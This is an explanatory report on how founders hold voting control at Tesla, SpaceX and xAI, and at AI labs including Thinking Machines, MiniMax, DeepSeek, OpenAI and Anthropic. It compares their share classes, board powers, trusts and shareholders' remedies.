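Elon Musk asked for more votes at Tesla in January 2024, two weeks before a Delaware judge cancelled his 2018 pay award. Tesla has a single class of stock with one vote per share, so he needed other shareholders to agree. In June 2026 his rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned his AI company xAI, went public with a share structure that gave him about 82% of the votes.

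### A quarter of Tesla's votes

Musk posted on 15 January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. Without that share, he "would prefer to build products outside of Tesla" (Fortune, 2025). He then owned about 13% of the company, down from 21.9% six years earlier. DailyAI's *Elon Musk would seek greater control of Tesla before advancing AI* (2024) attributes the request to a fear that Tesla might otherwise use its AI in unethical or badly aligned ways.

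Musk wanted enough votes at Tesla to be influential but not so many that nobody could overrule him. If he held 25% of the votes and everyone voted, defeating him would take more than two-thirds of the remaining votes. If he held 13%, it would take about 57%. On an earnings call in July 2025, he said he did not want activist shareholders to be able to oust him easily. He also accepted that the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy".

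Musk had also suggested a dual-class structure for Tesla (Fortune, 2026). But the exchanges' 1994 policy bars a company already listed with one class of shares from adopting one, so Tesla could raise his share of the vote only by giving him more ordinary stock. His threat to build AI elsewhere was credible because he had already founded xAI in March 2023.

### The 2025 award

A special committee of two Tesla directors spent seven months on a new pay plan for Musk, which the board approved on 3 September 2025. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, describes an award of up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years. Added to the 13% he already held, that would give Musk roughly the 25% he had asked for. To earn the full award, he would have to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet profit and product targets, including delivering a million robots.

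In a letter to shareholders that October, Tesla (2025) presented the vote as a choice whether to keep Musk as chief executive. The two largest proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote, opposed the award. Shareholders approved it on 6 November with more than 75% of the votes cast. It would have passed without insiders' votes, according to *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025).

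Outside shareholders chose to give Musk more voting power, though he had told them what he might do if they refused. Nasdaq's rules on stock awards required the vote, although Texas law did not, as Tesla explained in the proxy text reproduced in PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, so its directors had to consider the public good as well as profit. xAI had given up that status by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. Musk was then suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded as a non-profit, for abandoning its mission.

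xAI kept its public benefit status for about fourteen months. The status gave the company's mission some legal weight independent of Musk's wishes, but his control of the company did not preserve that status. Musk could still choose to pursue safe AI after xAI dropped it.

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus of 3 June, the company describes both as deals between businesses under common control. SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter it signed on 15 June 2026, allows it to carry on any lawful business and does not mention Mars or safe AI.

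Some Tesla shareholders wanted a part of the AI work Musk was doing elsewhere. According to a proposal reproduced in PRI's *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, investing in xAI would give Tesla a stake in a major AI company. Tesla invested about $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, and by May it owned 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of the class sold to the public.

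### SpaceX's shares and Musk's votes

SpaceX has Class A stock with one vote per share and Class B stock with ten. Its charter also authorises 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, which the board can issue without changing the charter. None were outstanding at the listing. The charter has no stapling rule to limit what Musk could sell if he received Class C shares. Google created its non-voting class years after going public, and Meta's was approved in October 2026 but has not yet taken effect; shareholders sued over both.

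SpaceX offered 555.6 million Class A shares at an expected price of $135, and the banks that managed the sale used their option to buy another 83.3 million. Musk held about 849 million Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares. His Class B shares include 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote but does not fully own until SpaceX meets certain targets.

| Holder, after the offering | Share of equity | Share of votes |
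| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, shares he fully owns | 36.2% | 62.1% |
| Musk, restricted shares | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Everyone else | 53.9% | 17.7% |

Musk owns 46.1% of the equity and has 82.3% of the votes (53.0 billion of 64.4 billion). He would have 89.5% if all his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, but some of his carry one vote, and other people own about 477 million of the ten-vote Class B shares. The prospectus also gives a figure of 84.4%, which includes 350 million Class B shares that he could acquire by exercising options.

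The gap between Musk's share of the votes and his share of the equity is about 36 percentage points, or 46 if his restricted shares are counted in his votes but not his equity. At the expected price, investors in the offering paid about $86 billion for 4.9% of the equity and 1% of the votes.

### Votes on shares he has not earned

SpaceX granted Musk 1 billion of the restricted shares in January 2026. To earn them, he must still be employed by SpaceX when it has established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The company must also reach a series of market values, from $500 billion for the first part of the award to $7.5 trillion for the last.

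The other 302 million came from an award xAI made to Musk in November 2025. He had earned about 25 million Class A shares under it and could earn more as the company's value rose. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced this award with restricted Class B shares, which are harder to earn because SpaceX must also build data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. But the exchange gave Musk 3 billion votes in place of 25 million, and he could cast all of them immediately.

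Musk can vote his restricted SpaceX shares even if the colony remains unbuilt for decades, whereas he gets the votes from his 2025 Tesla award only as Tesla meets its targets. The restricted shares make little difference to his control of SpaceX at present, because he would have about 78% of the votes without them.

Musk's restricted shares could let him choose a majority of the board even if he sold his other stock. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. If Musk sold every share he fully owns and all the buyers' shares became Class A, his restricted shares would carry only about 45% of the total vote but would make up 73% of Class B. He would have to remain employed to keep those shares, and he had agreed not to sell any stock for 366 days after the offering.

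### Who can remove him

Class B shareholders elect five of SpaceX's eight directors, and Musk's overall voting majority lets him choose the other three. The charter makes him chairman and chief executive "if willing" and requires a majority of Class B to approve his removal from either post or from the board. Fortune (2026) reports that the heads of three large public pension systems objected in May 2026 that he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

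This goes further than ordinary voting control. Allegro's board could replace Eldon Klaassen despite his majority, but SpaceX's board could not replace Musk, even if every other director agreed that he was no longer fit to lead. Musk had told Tesla's investors that a board should keep that power.

SpaceX's charter has no sunset clause. Class B shares lose their extra votes when Musk sells them, but not if he gives them to relatives, family trusts or charities whose boards his family controls. His heirs could inherit shares with ten votes each. If he stopped working at SpaceX, he would keep the votes on all the shares he fully owns. Only Musk and recipients such as his family can be issued new Class B shares. Other holders' Class B shares convert when sold, so his percentage of the class will tend to rise.

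### Lawsuits and conflicts of interest

Like Tesla, SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and has adopted the full 3% ownership threshold for shareholder suits on the company's behalf. At the expected offering price, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion. Smaller holders can pool their shares, but of the people named in the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, a director, reach 3% alone.

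SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* require shareholders to bring almost all other disputes, including federal securities claims, in the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders also give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions unless the company agrees. SpaceX told investors that these terms would make the application of Texas law more consistent but might discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive.

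Several of Musk's companies could do business with SpaceX or compete with it. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. Gracias, who sat on the Tesla committee that approved Musk's 2018 award, runs the investment firm Valor. Valor leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts that will cost about $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX expected to put Gracias on the committee that sets executives' pay and nominates directors, although its board does not count him as independent. SpaceX's audit committee, which has independent members, will review most deals with insiders.

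The charter also lets directors take business opportunities for themselves or their other companies. Law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) say in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that Musk could take any opportunity presented to SpaceX. That is slightly too broad, because the charter excludes opportunities that reach a director solely through their role at SpaceX. But Musk runs so many companies that he could often say an idea came to him in another capacity. He could develop a promising AI project at another company, just as he had threatened to develop AI outside Tesla, and SpaceX's shareholders would have little recourse.

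### The case from Mars and safe AI

The strongest argument for Musk's control is that investors would probably never wait for a city on Mars, which would cost an enormous amount and might not earn anything in their lifetimes. Shareholders with ordinary votes might well keep SpaceX's profitable satellite internet business and drop the rest. Musk also sees the city as a refuge if AI goes badly wrong on Earth. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes Grok, its family of AI models, as part of a mission to understand the universe through "truth-seeking" AI.

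Musk's votes would protect these aims for as long as he remained committed to them. The Mars award gives him a financial reason to continue, but it depends on a million people moving to Mars, and his other SpaceX stock is worth far more. Nothing in the charter would stop him from abandoning the settlement or spending the money on something else. The safety argument he made at Tesla also supports less control than he has at SpaceX, because he wanted other Tesla shareholders to be able to overrule him.

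### Objections and SpaceX's replies

The pension officials, who together oversaw more than $1 trillion, wrote to SpaceX on 13 May, a week before it published its prospectus. The NYC Comptroller (2026) summarised their view that no company of this size had brought such a management-friendly structure to American public markets. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller and one of the signatories, told Bloomberg (2026) that the letter got no answer. He did not plan to exclude SpaceX from the city's funds, and said he would press for changes as a shareholder.

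On 9 June, a broader group of investors, the Council of Institutional Investors, asked for one vote per share in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Failing that, it wanted the seven-year limit on unequal voting rights that it had proposed to the exchanges in 2018. It also asked for more independent directors and an end to forced arbitration, and objected that insiders could start selling some shares within two or three months. Buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus only if they can trace their shares to that offering, which becomes nearly impossible once insiders' shares are mixed in. The charter SpaceX signed on 15 June had no sunset clause.

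Bebchuk and Kastiel address their criticism to investors who admire Musk. They argue that someone may trust him to make SpaceX more valuable without trusting him to divide that value fairly. He was 54 at the listing and might be a poor leader at 74 or 84. He could also sell most of his stock and keep control, or spend his time elsewhere, as he did while running Tesla, when he bought Twitter and later worked for the government. The restricted shares strengthen the point about selling, because they could let him keep control of a majority of the board without any stock that he fully owned.

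SpaceX says its anti-takeover terms discourage coercive bids and encourage a would-be buyer to negotiate with the board, which might get shareholders a better price. These reasons are conventional and reasonable, but Musk's 82% of the votes would already stop any hostile bid.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends founders' extra votes more fully. It argues that critics who focus on the wedge between votes and equity punish founders for giving their wealth to charity, since a founder who donates stock has less equity but may keep the votes. It also objects that a time limit would end the control of founders who had proved themselves. The charity argument is a fair objection to ownership thresholds, but not to a seven-year limit, which would apply however much a founder gave away. Under the Council's proposal, a successful founder could ask shareholders for more time.

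### What Tesla's shareholders could still refuse

Tesla and SpaceX are under the same state's law, so they differ mainly in how their votes are distributed. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk's stake in Tesla was about 20% in November 2025, probably including stock options.

| Decision | Tesla | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new stock award for Musk | Other shareholders can vote it down | Musk's votes are enough to approve it |
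| Electing directors | Other shareholders can outvote Musk | Musk can choose the whole board |
| Dismissing Musk as chief executive | The board can do it | Only a majority of Class B can allow it, and Musk has that majority |
| A merger that needs shareholders' approval | Other shareholders can block it | Musk can approve or block it |

Tesla's shareholders have not used this power to block Musk's pay, approving the 2018 award twice and the 2025 award once. They could not make him develop AI at Tesla, so refusing him voting power risked losing the work to another of his companies. Tesla still had to set performance targets, explain the award and persuade its investors, whereas SpaceX's board granted the Mars award before the company had public shareholders.

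Musk's votes at SpaceX could also make it easier for him to merge the company with Tesla, as Sen, Kerber and McGee point out in a Reuters report. He could approve the merger at SpaceX with his own votes, but Tesla's other shareholders could still reject the terms. If they accepted SpaceX's Class A stock for their shares, they would lose the power to block his later proposals.

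## Founder control at newer AI labs

Elon Musk could not get extra votes at Tesla because it had already listed with a single class of stock. Founders of several newer AI labs have avoided that problem by settling control while their companies were private. Private companies publish much less about their governance than listed ones, so the evidence is uneven. MiniMax, a Chinese lab that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, has filed its terms in full, but those at Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, are known only from press reports.

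### A director who can outvote the board

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer. In spring 2025 she told potential investors that the company was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a deal led by Andreessen Horowitz. According to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, documents shared with those investors gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. The founding team would also have shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones, according to the same report, cited in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). Thinking Machines declined to comment. The round had not closed, so the final terms may have differed.

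On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each, so she would win five to four even if they all opposed her. Adding directors would not change this, because with *n* other directors she has *n* + 1 votes out of 2*n* + 1, which is always more than half. The other directors' votes would count only if she chose not to vote or had to stand aside because of a conflict of interest.

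Delaware law allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, but founders have rarely asked for this. Super-voting shares alone do not stop a board from acting against a founder, as Eldon Klaassen found at Allegro. Murati's reported vote would prevent the other directors from dismissing her as chief executive or selling the company without her agreement. SpaceX's charter gives Musk similar protection against dismissal, but Murati's vote would decide every question before the board.

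Murati would have this vote as a director, so shareholders could presumably end it by removing her from the board. The 100-vote shares would make that very difficult. If only the founding team had them and every other share carried one vote, the team would need only about 1% of the stock for a majority. Murati would share that majority with the rest of the team.

Murati's duty of loyalty to the company as a director would still limit her control. Venture investors also commonly negotiate contractual vetoes over matters such as a sale of the company, which a board vote does not override.

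### Departures and new money at Thinking Machines

Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that several key employees left Thinking Machines within about a week in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November, some to Meta. Although Murati's reported votes could stop investors from removing her, they could not keep researchers at the company, and a young lab has few other assets.

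The departures may also have changed who holds the founding team's votes. If those who left kept their 100-vote shares, employees of OpenAI or Meta could be voting on a competitor's affairs. If those shares lost their extra votes, the founders who stayed would have gained voting power. Thinking Machines has not said which happened.

Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines Lab. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a valuation of $40 billion or more, over three times the figure in January. Later reports raised the likely size of the round to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from the chipmaker Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The company was still preparing the round in November.

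Raising $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation would barely dilute the founders' votes. The new investors would own 11.1% of the company. If the founding team had owned 30% beforehand, its stake would fall to 26.7%, but its share of the vote would fall only from 97.7% to 97.3%, assuming the new shares carried one vote each. The investors could reduce Murati's control only by making their investment conditional on a change of terms. It is not publicly known whether any have done so, or whether her board vote is still in force.

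Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). A board is a weak check on a chief executive who can outvote everyone else. She might reply that a lab also needs protection from its investors and that outside regulation is the better check on its founder.

### Why investors accept such terms

A venture capital fund usually buys a minority stake and expects a few great successes to cover the losses from many failures. Its stake would not give it control under ordinary terms either, so it gives up less by accepting founder control than a buyer of the whole business would. It would also lose far more by missing an investment as successful as Google than by having little influence on the board.

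Founders who can plausibly build a leading AI lab are scarce, and investors compete to back them. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that Murati had "extreme leverage" because of her record and the size of the opportunity. In 25 years as an investor, he had seen a board vote like hers only once before, a few weeks earlier. He also thought it solved a problem for founders, since each funding round tends to add an investor to the board until investors outnumber everyone else. A vote that grows with the board keeps them from outvoting the founder.

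Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said an investor might justify the risk as "buying an option in the next Meta". If the company failed, he said, a larger one such as Microsoft might still pay $1 billion or $2 billion to acquire its staff. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If they paid $2 billion for a fifth of a company that later sold for $2 billion, the preference would entitle them to the full $2 billion instead of $400 million.

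This reasoning has two weaknesses. A liquidation preference pays out only if the company is sold, and the founder would have the deciding vote on a sale. The departures of January 2026 also showed that a competitor can hire a lab's staff without buying the lab, which leaves the lab's investors with nothing. Butler's floor probably offered less protection than it seemed to in 2025, though the $40 billion valuation suggests that investors were thinking much more about success than failure.

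Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures expected board votes like Murati's to stay rare because they defeat the purpose of having a board. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings was less concerned, saying that such terms sometimes only put in writing that the founder is already in charge. That fairly describes many start-ups while they are doing well. But the terms matter when the founder and the board disagree about something important, because a board with ordinary votes could then overrule or replace the founder.

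Investors in a later funding round can also insist on more conventional terms if the company has disappointed. This can limit a founder's control at an AI lab that spends heavily on computing, because the lab has to raise money often, but only for as long as it needs investors' cash. Investors have the most leverage when the company is weak, so they can do little to restrain a founder whose lab is succeeding commercially but taking dangerous risks.

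### MiniMax's filed terms

MiniMax develops large AI models and consumer products based on them. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares, and only its two founders, Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi, hold Class B shares. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Yan, the chairman and chief executive, holds 25.2% of the equity and 71.5% of the votes, a gap of about 46 percentage points.

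As Hong Kong's rules require, every share has just one vote on five reserved matters:

- changes to the company's constitution
- changes to the rights of any class of shares
- the appointment or removal of independent directors
- the appointment or removal of auditors
- a voluntary winding-up

The table shows how much this changes each holder's position. It uses the share counts in the annual report and leaves out stock options, so Yun's figures are slightly below the company's own.

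| Holder | Votes on ordinary matters | Votes on reserved matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan | 71.5% | 25.2% |
| Yun | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Alibaba | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Everyone else | 18.0% | 59.9% |

Yan can therefore choose six of MiniMax's nine directors by himself but needs other shareholders' support to elect the three independent ones. Those three cannot outvote the rest of the board, but they review conflicts of interest between the company and Yan. MiniMax told investors before the listing that Yan must abstain if shareholders vote on a deal in which he has a material interest. The founder of a Delaware company can now avoid such a vote by using a special committee. Yan's quarter of the vote on reserved matters cannot pass anything alone, but it would block a change that needed three-quarters.

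The founders' extra votes have no time limit, but they end on events that Hong Kong's rules prescribe, including death, departure from the board and a stock exchange decision that a founder is no longer fit to be a director. Yan's heirs could not inherit ten-vote shares, whereas Musk's heirs could at SpaceX. The other shareholders could not end Yan's extra votes by removing him from the board, because he is an executive director and his extra votes count when shareholders vote on removing an executive director.

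Both founders signed undertakings to follow the exchange's rules on extra votes, and any shareholder can enforce those undertakings in Hong Kong's courts. They cover only those rules, not the founders' conduct in general. Enforcing them is still much easier than suing at SpaceX, where shareholders need 3% of the stock to bring a claim on the company's behalf.

MiniMax says its structure lets it benefit from Yan's "continuing vision and leadership", but warns that his interests may differ from those of other shareholders. It also credits the founders' reputation and experience with attracting investors before the company had much revenue, which fits the view that scarce founders can set their terms. The company's stated mission is "Intelligence with Everyone", but the list of events that end the extra votes doesn't mention it, so Yan could abandon the mission and keep all his votes.

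In June 2026, less than six months after listing, MiniMax was seeking a second listing in mainland China, according to taibo.cn. New shares sold there would be unlikely to end Yan's voting majority, because MiniMax could issue about 448 million more one-vote shares before he lost it. In the spring, the company had 314 million shares in total.

### DeepSeek and control by ownership

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, does not need super-voting shares to control it because he owns most of it. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek until 2026, so no outside investors diluted his stake. Digitimes reports that company registry filings from April 2026 show his direct stake rising from 1% to 34%. A partnership held the other 66%. Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026) puts his total ownership at 84.3%,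 including his interest in that partnership.

DeepSeek took its first outside money in June, about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Investors had to put it into a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), citing The Information. In a limited partnership, the manager makes the decisions and the other partners mostly supply money. Liang committed 20 billion yuan of his own. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the investors accepted a five-year lockup, with an exception for China's national AI fund.

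Liang would have kept his majority without the partnership. Sacra values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan after the round, so the outsiders' 30 billion bought roughly 8.5% of the company. If Liang owned 84.3% beforehand, he would own about 78% afterwards, including what he bought. The partnership probably matters more because it keeps outside investors from having shareholder rights in DeepSeek, such as a vote or a say in choosing directors.

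The investors' willingness to accept this is further evidence of a founder's bargaining power. Liang repeatedly told them that he was committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work (Jiang and Chen, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*), so they could not later say that he had hidden his priorities.

Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek paused a second funding round in July, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China spread online. Sacra cites a report that the company raised $15.9 billion in October at a valuation of $90 billion. Even if Liang contributed none of that money, he would still own about 64% of the company.

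Liang owns 78% of DeepSeek's equity, which gives him a different incentive from most founders with super-voting shares. He would bear 78 cents of every dollar the company gave up for research or caution, while Yan would bear about 25 cents at MiniMax. Liang therefore has a much stronger financial reason to avoid waste, but restraint for the sake of a mission would also cost him more. Outsiders have no more power to replace him than they would if he held super-voting shares.

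### OpenAI's special votes belong to its foundation

OpenAI filed draft listing papers confidentially in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The company's published terms do not give Altman or other executives extra votes. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all equity holders own the same type of stock and that only the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has special voting rights. The foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. These terms could still change before a listing.

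OpenAI's foundation controls the board through a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% of the equity. As Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, it could sell that whole stake and still control the board. A founder in that position would have no financial reason to care what a decision cost the company. But the foundation has a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, and California's attorney general can enforce it. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, see this as a risk that investors should hear more about.

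The foundation's independence from the business is harder to judge because mostly the same people run both. When OpenAI adopted the structure in October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so the foundation's directors were mostly appointing themselves to that board. One of the seven was due to leave it within a year.

Altman has one of the eight votes on the foundation's board and, by his own account, no equity in OpenAI. He said in October 2026 that the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Page and Brin made a similar promise in 2004 and had enough votes to keep it. Altman would need the foundation's directors to agree with him to keep his promise, and they could replace him if he broke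 it.

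## Anthropic: a founders' majority beside an independent trust

Anthropic, which a group from OpenAI founded in January 2021, divides its special votes between its founders and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whereas a foundation holds all of OpenAI's. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. When the company went public in November 2026, seven founders got 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, although they owned about 9% of the company.

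### Control before the listing

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes how the company's charter worked just before the listing. Common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected one director, and the trust elected the other four.

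One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left the trust's directors with three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore went at least four months without the board majority it had a right to.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company had to notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes of stock agreed.

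The trust also had its own governing agreement, which was not public. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque. In June, Fortune (2026) had described a paper by scholars who thought Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. According to Fortune, one key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination, or "kill switch"; loops likewise presumed that the unpublished agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

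Anthropic asked these shareholders to approve the founders' new votes before the listing, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. After the listing, stock exchanges would not have let Anthropic take voting power from public shareholders in this way.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which carry no economic rights.

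| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
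| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The single Class F share always casts slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, it would carry about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic issued another 2 billion, it would carry about 12.05 billion. Issuing more Class A shares therefore does not dilute the founders' majority, whereas issuing more voting shares at Meta could dilute Zuckerberg's.

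Class N lets companies that do business with Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google, own large stakes without a vote. These shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who can then vote. This slightly dilutes every other Class A vote but doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that a charitable fund set up by Anthropic received 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of all the company's stock.

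### Who decides what

According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the trust elects four directors after the listing. Classes F and A together elect the other three, who include both Amodeis. Class F has 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can choose all three.

Delaware's ordinary division of powers between directors and shareholders then determines who makes most decisions. The table assumes that all seven board seats are filled and omits any special procedure for bypassing the trust.

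| Decision | Who can make it | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing or removing four directors | The trust | Nobody else |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Nobody else |
| Passing a shareholder proposal | The founders | The founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust's four directors |
| Selling the company or changing its charter | The board and the founders together | Either of them |
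| Releasing a model | Management, under the board's supervision | A majority of the board |

The person with most of the votes at Meta or SpaceX can choose the whole board, but Anthropic's founders cannot vote out the trust's directors, who could dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected. The founders' 50.1% majority therefore gives them much less control than it appears to. It is most useful for defeating outsiders' proposals and refusing a takeover.

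The trust has limits too. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose and advise directors, but they cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them, which may take too long when the release is days away.

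Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Dropping that status, as Musk's xAI did, would normally require the agreement of both the board and the founders.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The founders hold their share through the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members, any four of the seven, can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

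Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began and whom the company often calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven founders in the controlling group. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. "Founder" here means someone on a list, which need not include everyone who helped start the company.

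If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Class F votes would too, and it would pass. This should be rare at first, because seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no. If one founder left and was not replaced, three of the remaining six could deadlock the vote and hand the decision to Class A. A faction that agreed with public investors would then have a reason not to compromise.

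Sharing the vote is a safeguard against one founder's bad judgment. Musk can change SpaceX's priorities alone, while Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree. But the seven founders left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and they have stayed united for more than five years. They seem more likely to share a mistake about AI than seven directors from different backgrounds would be.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

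In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed to supervise.

Anthropic's wording is consistent with employees having a vote on whether to change the trust's powers. The company says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Anthropic's directors, and that employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, which such a vote would also fit.

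Under Delaware's default rules, the founders and employees could not do it. A charter amendment that took away the Class T share's rights would need three approvals:

- a resolution of the board, most of whose members the trust elects
- a majority of the general vote, which the founders have
- the consent of the trust itself, as the only holder of the affected class

Employees do not appear in this list, and the founders can supply only one of the three. Mowshowitz's reading therefore requires a special provision that bypasses the trust's consent, and perhaps the board as well. His reading is plausible, but neither the prospectus's opening description of the five classes nor his list of main findings gives the necessary votes, so the required majority of employees remains an open question here.

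If that majority were set at half of the employees, a popular chief executive could probably get their support in a dispute with the trustees. A requirement of 80% or 90% would protect the trust in most disputes, while still allowing nearly everyone at the company, acting together, to remove trustees who had become incompetent or hostile to the mission.

Employees are also an odd group to give this vote to. Many joined Anthropic because they cared about AI safety, and they know more about its systems than any outside investor, so they may be the first to notice a reckless decision. But managers decide whom to hire and dismiss, and employees who own stock lose money if the trust holds back a profitable product. Their vote is probably a better check on founders who abandon the mission openly than on founders who compromise it gradually for commercial reasons.

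### How the founders' majority could end

Lichtenberg reports that Class F ends if the number of founders in the Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days. Founders can lose their place in the LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F has no fixed end date, so Anthropic would not meet the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors wants on unequal voting rights.

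Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. It takes four of seven members to direct the Class F share, but if only three remained, two could direct it and would still control 50.1% of the general vote. If both Amodei siblings were among those three, they could control the share by themselves.

Succession could prolong the founders' majority. The prospectus lets the founders name ranked successors and keep the names confidential, according to Dina. Lichtenberg describes the minimum of three in terms of the original founders, but Reuters, which saw an earlier copy of the filing, reported that successors count too. If successors do count, the majority could outlast all seven founders and pass to people whose names were not disclosed when public shareholders bought their stock. By contrast, MiniMax's founder in Hong Kong cannot pass on his extra votes.

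KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that once Class F ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Only one group will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes could not replace all the directors at a single meeting. Most large American companies have since given them up.

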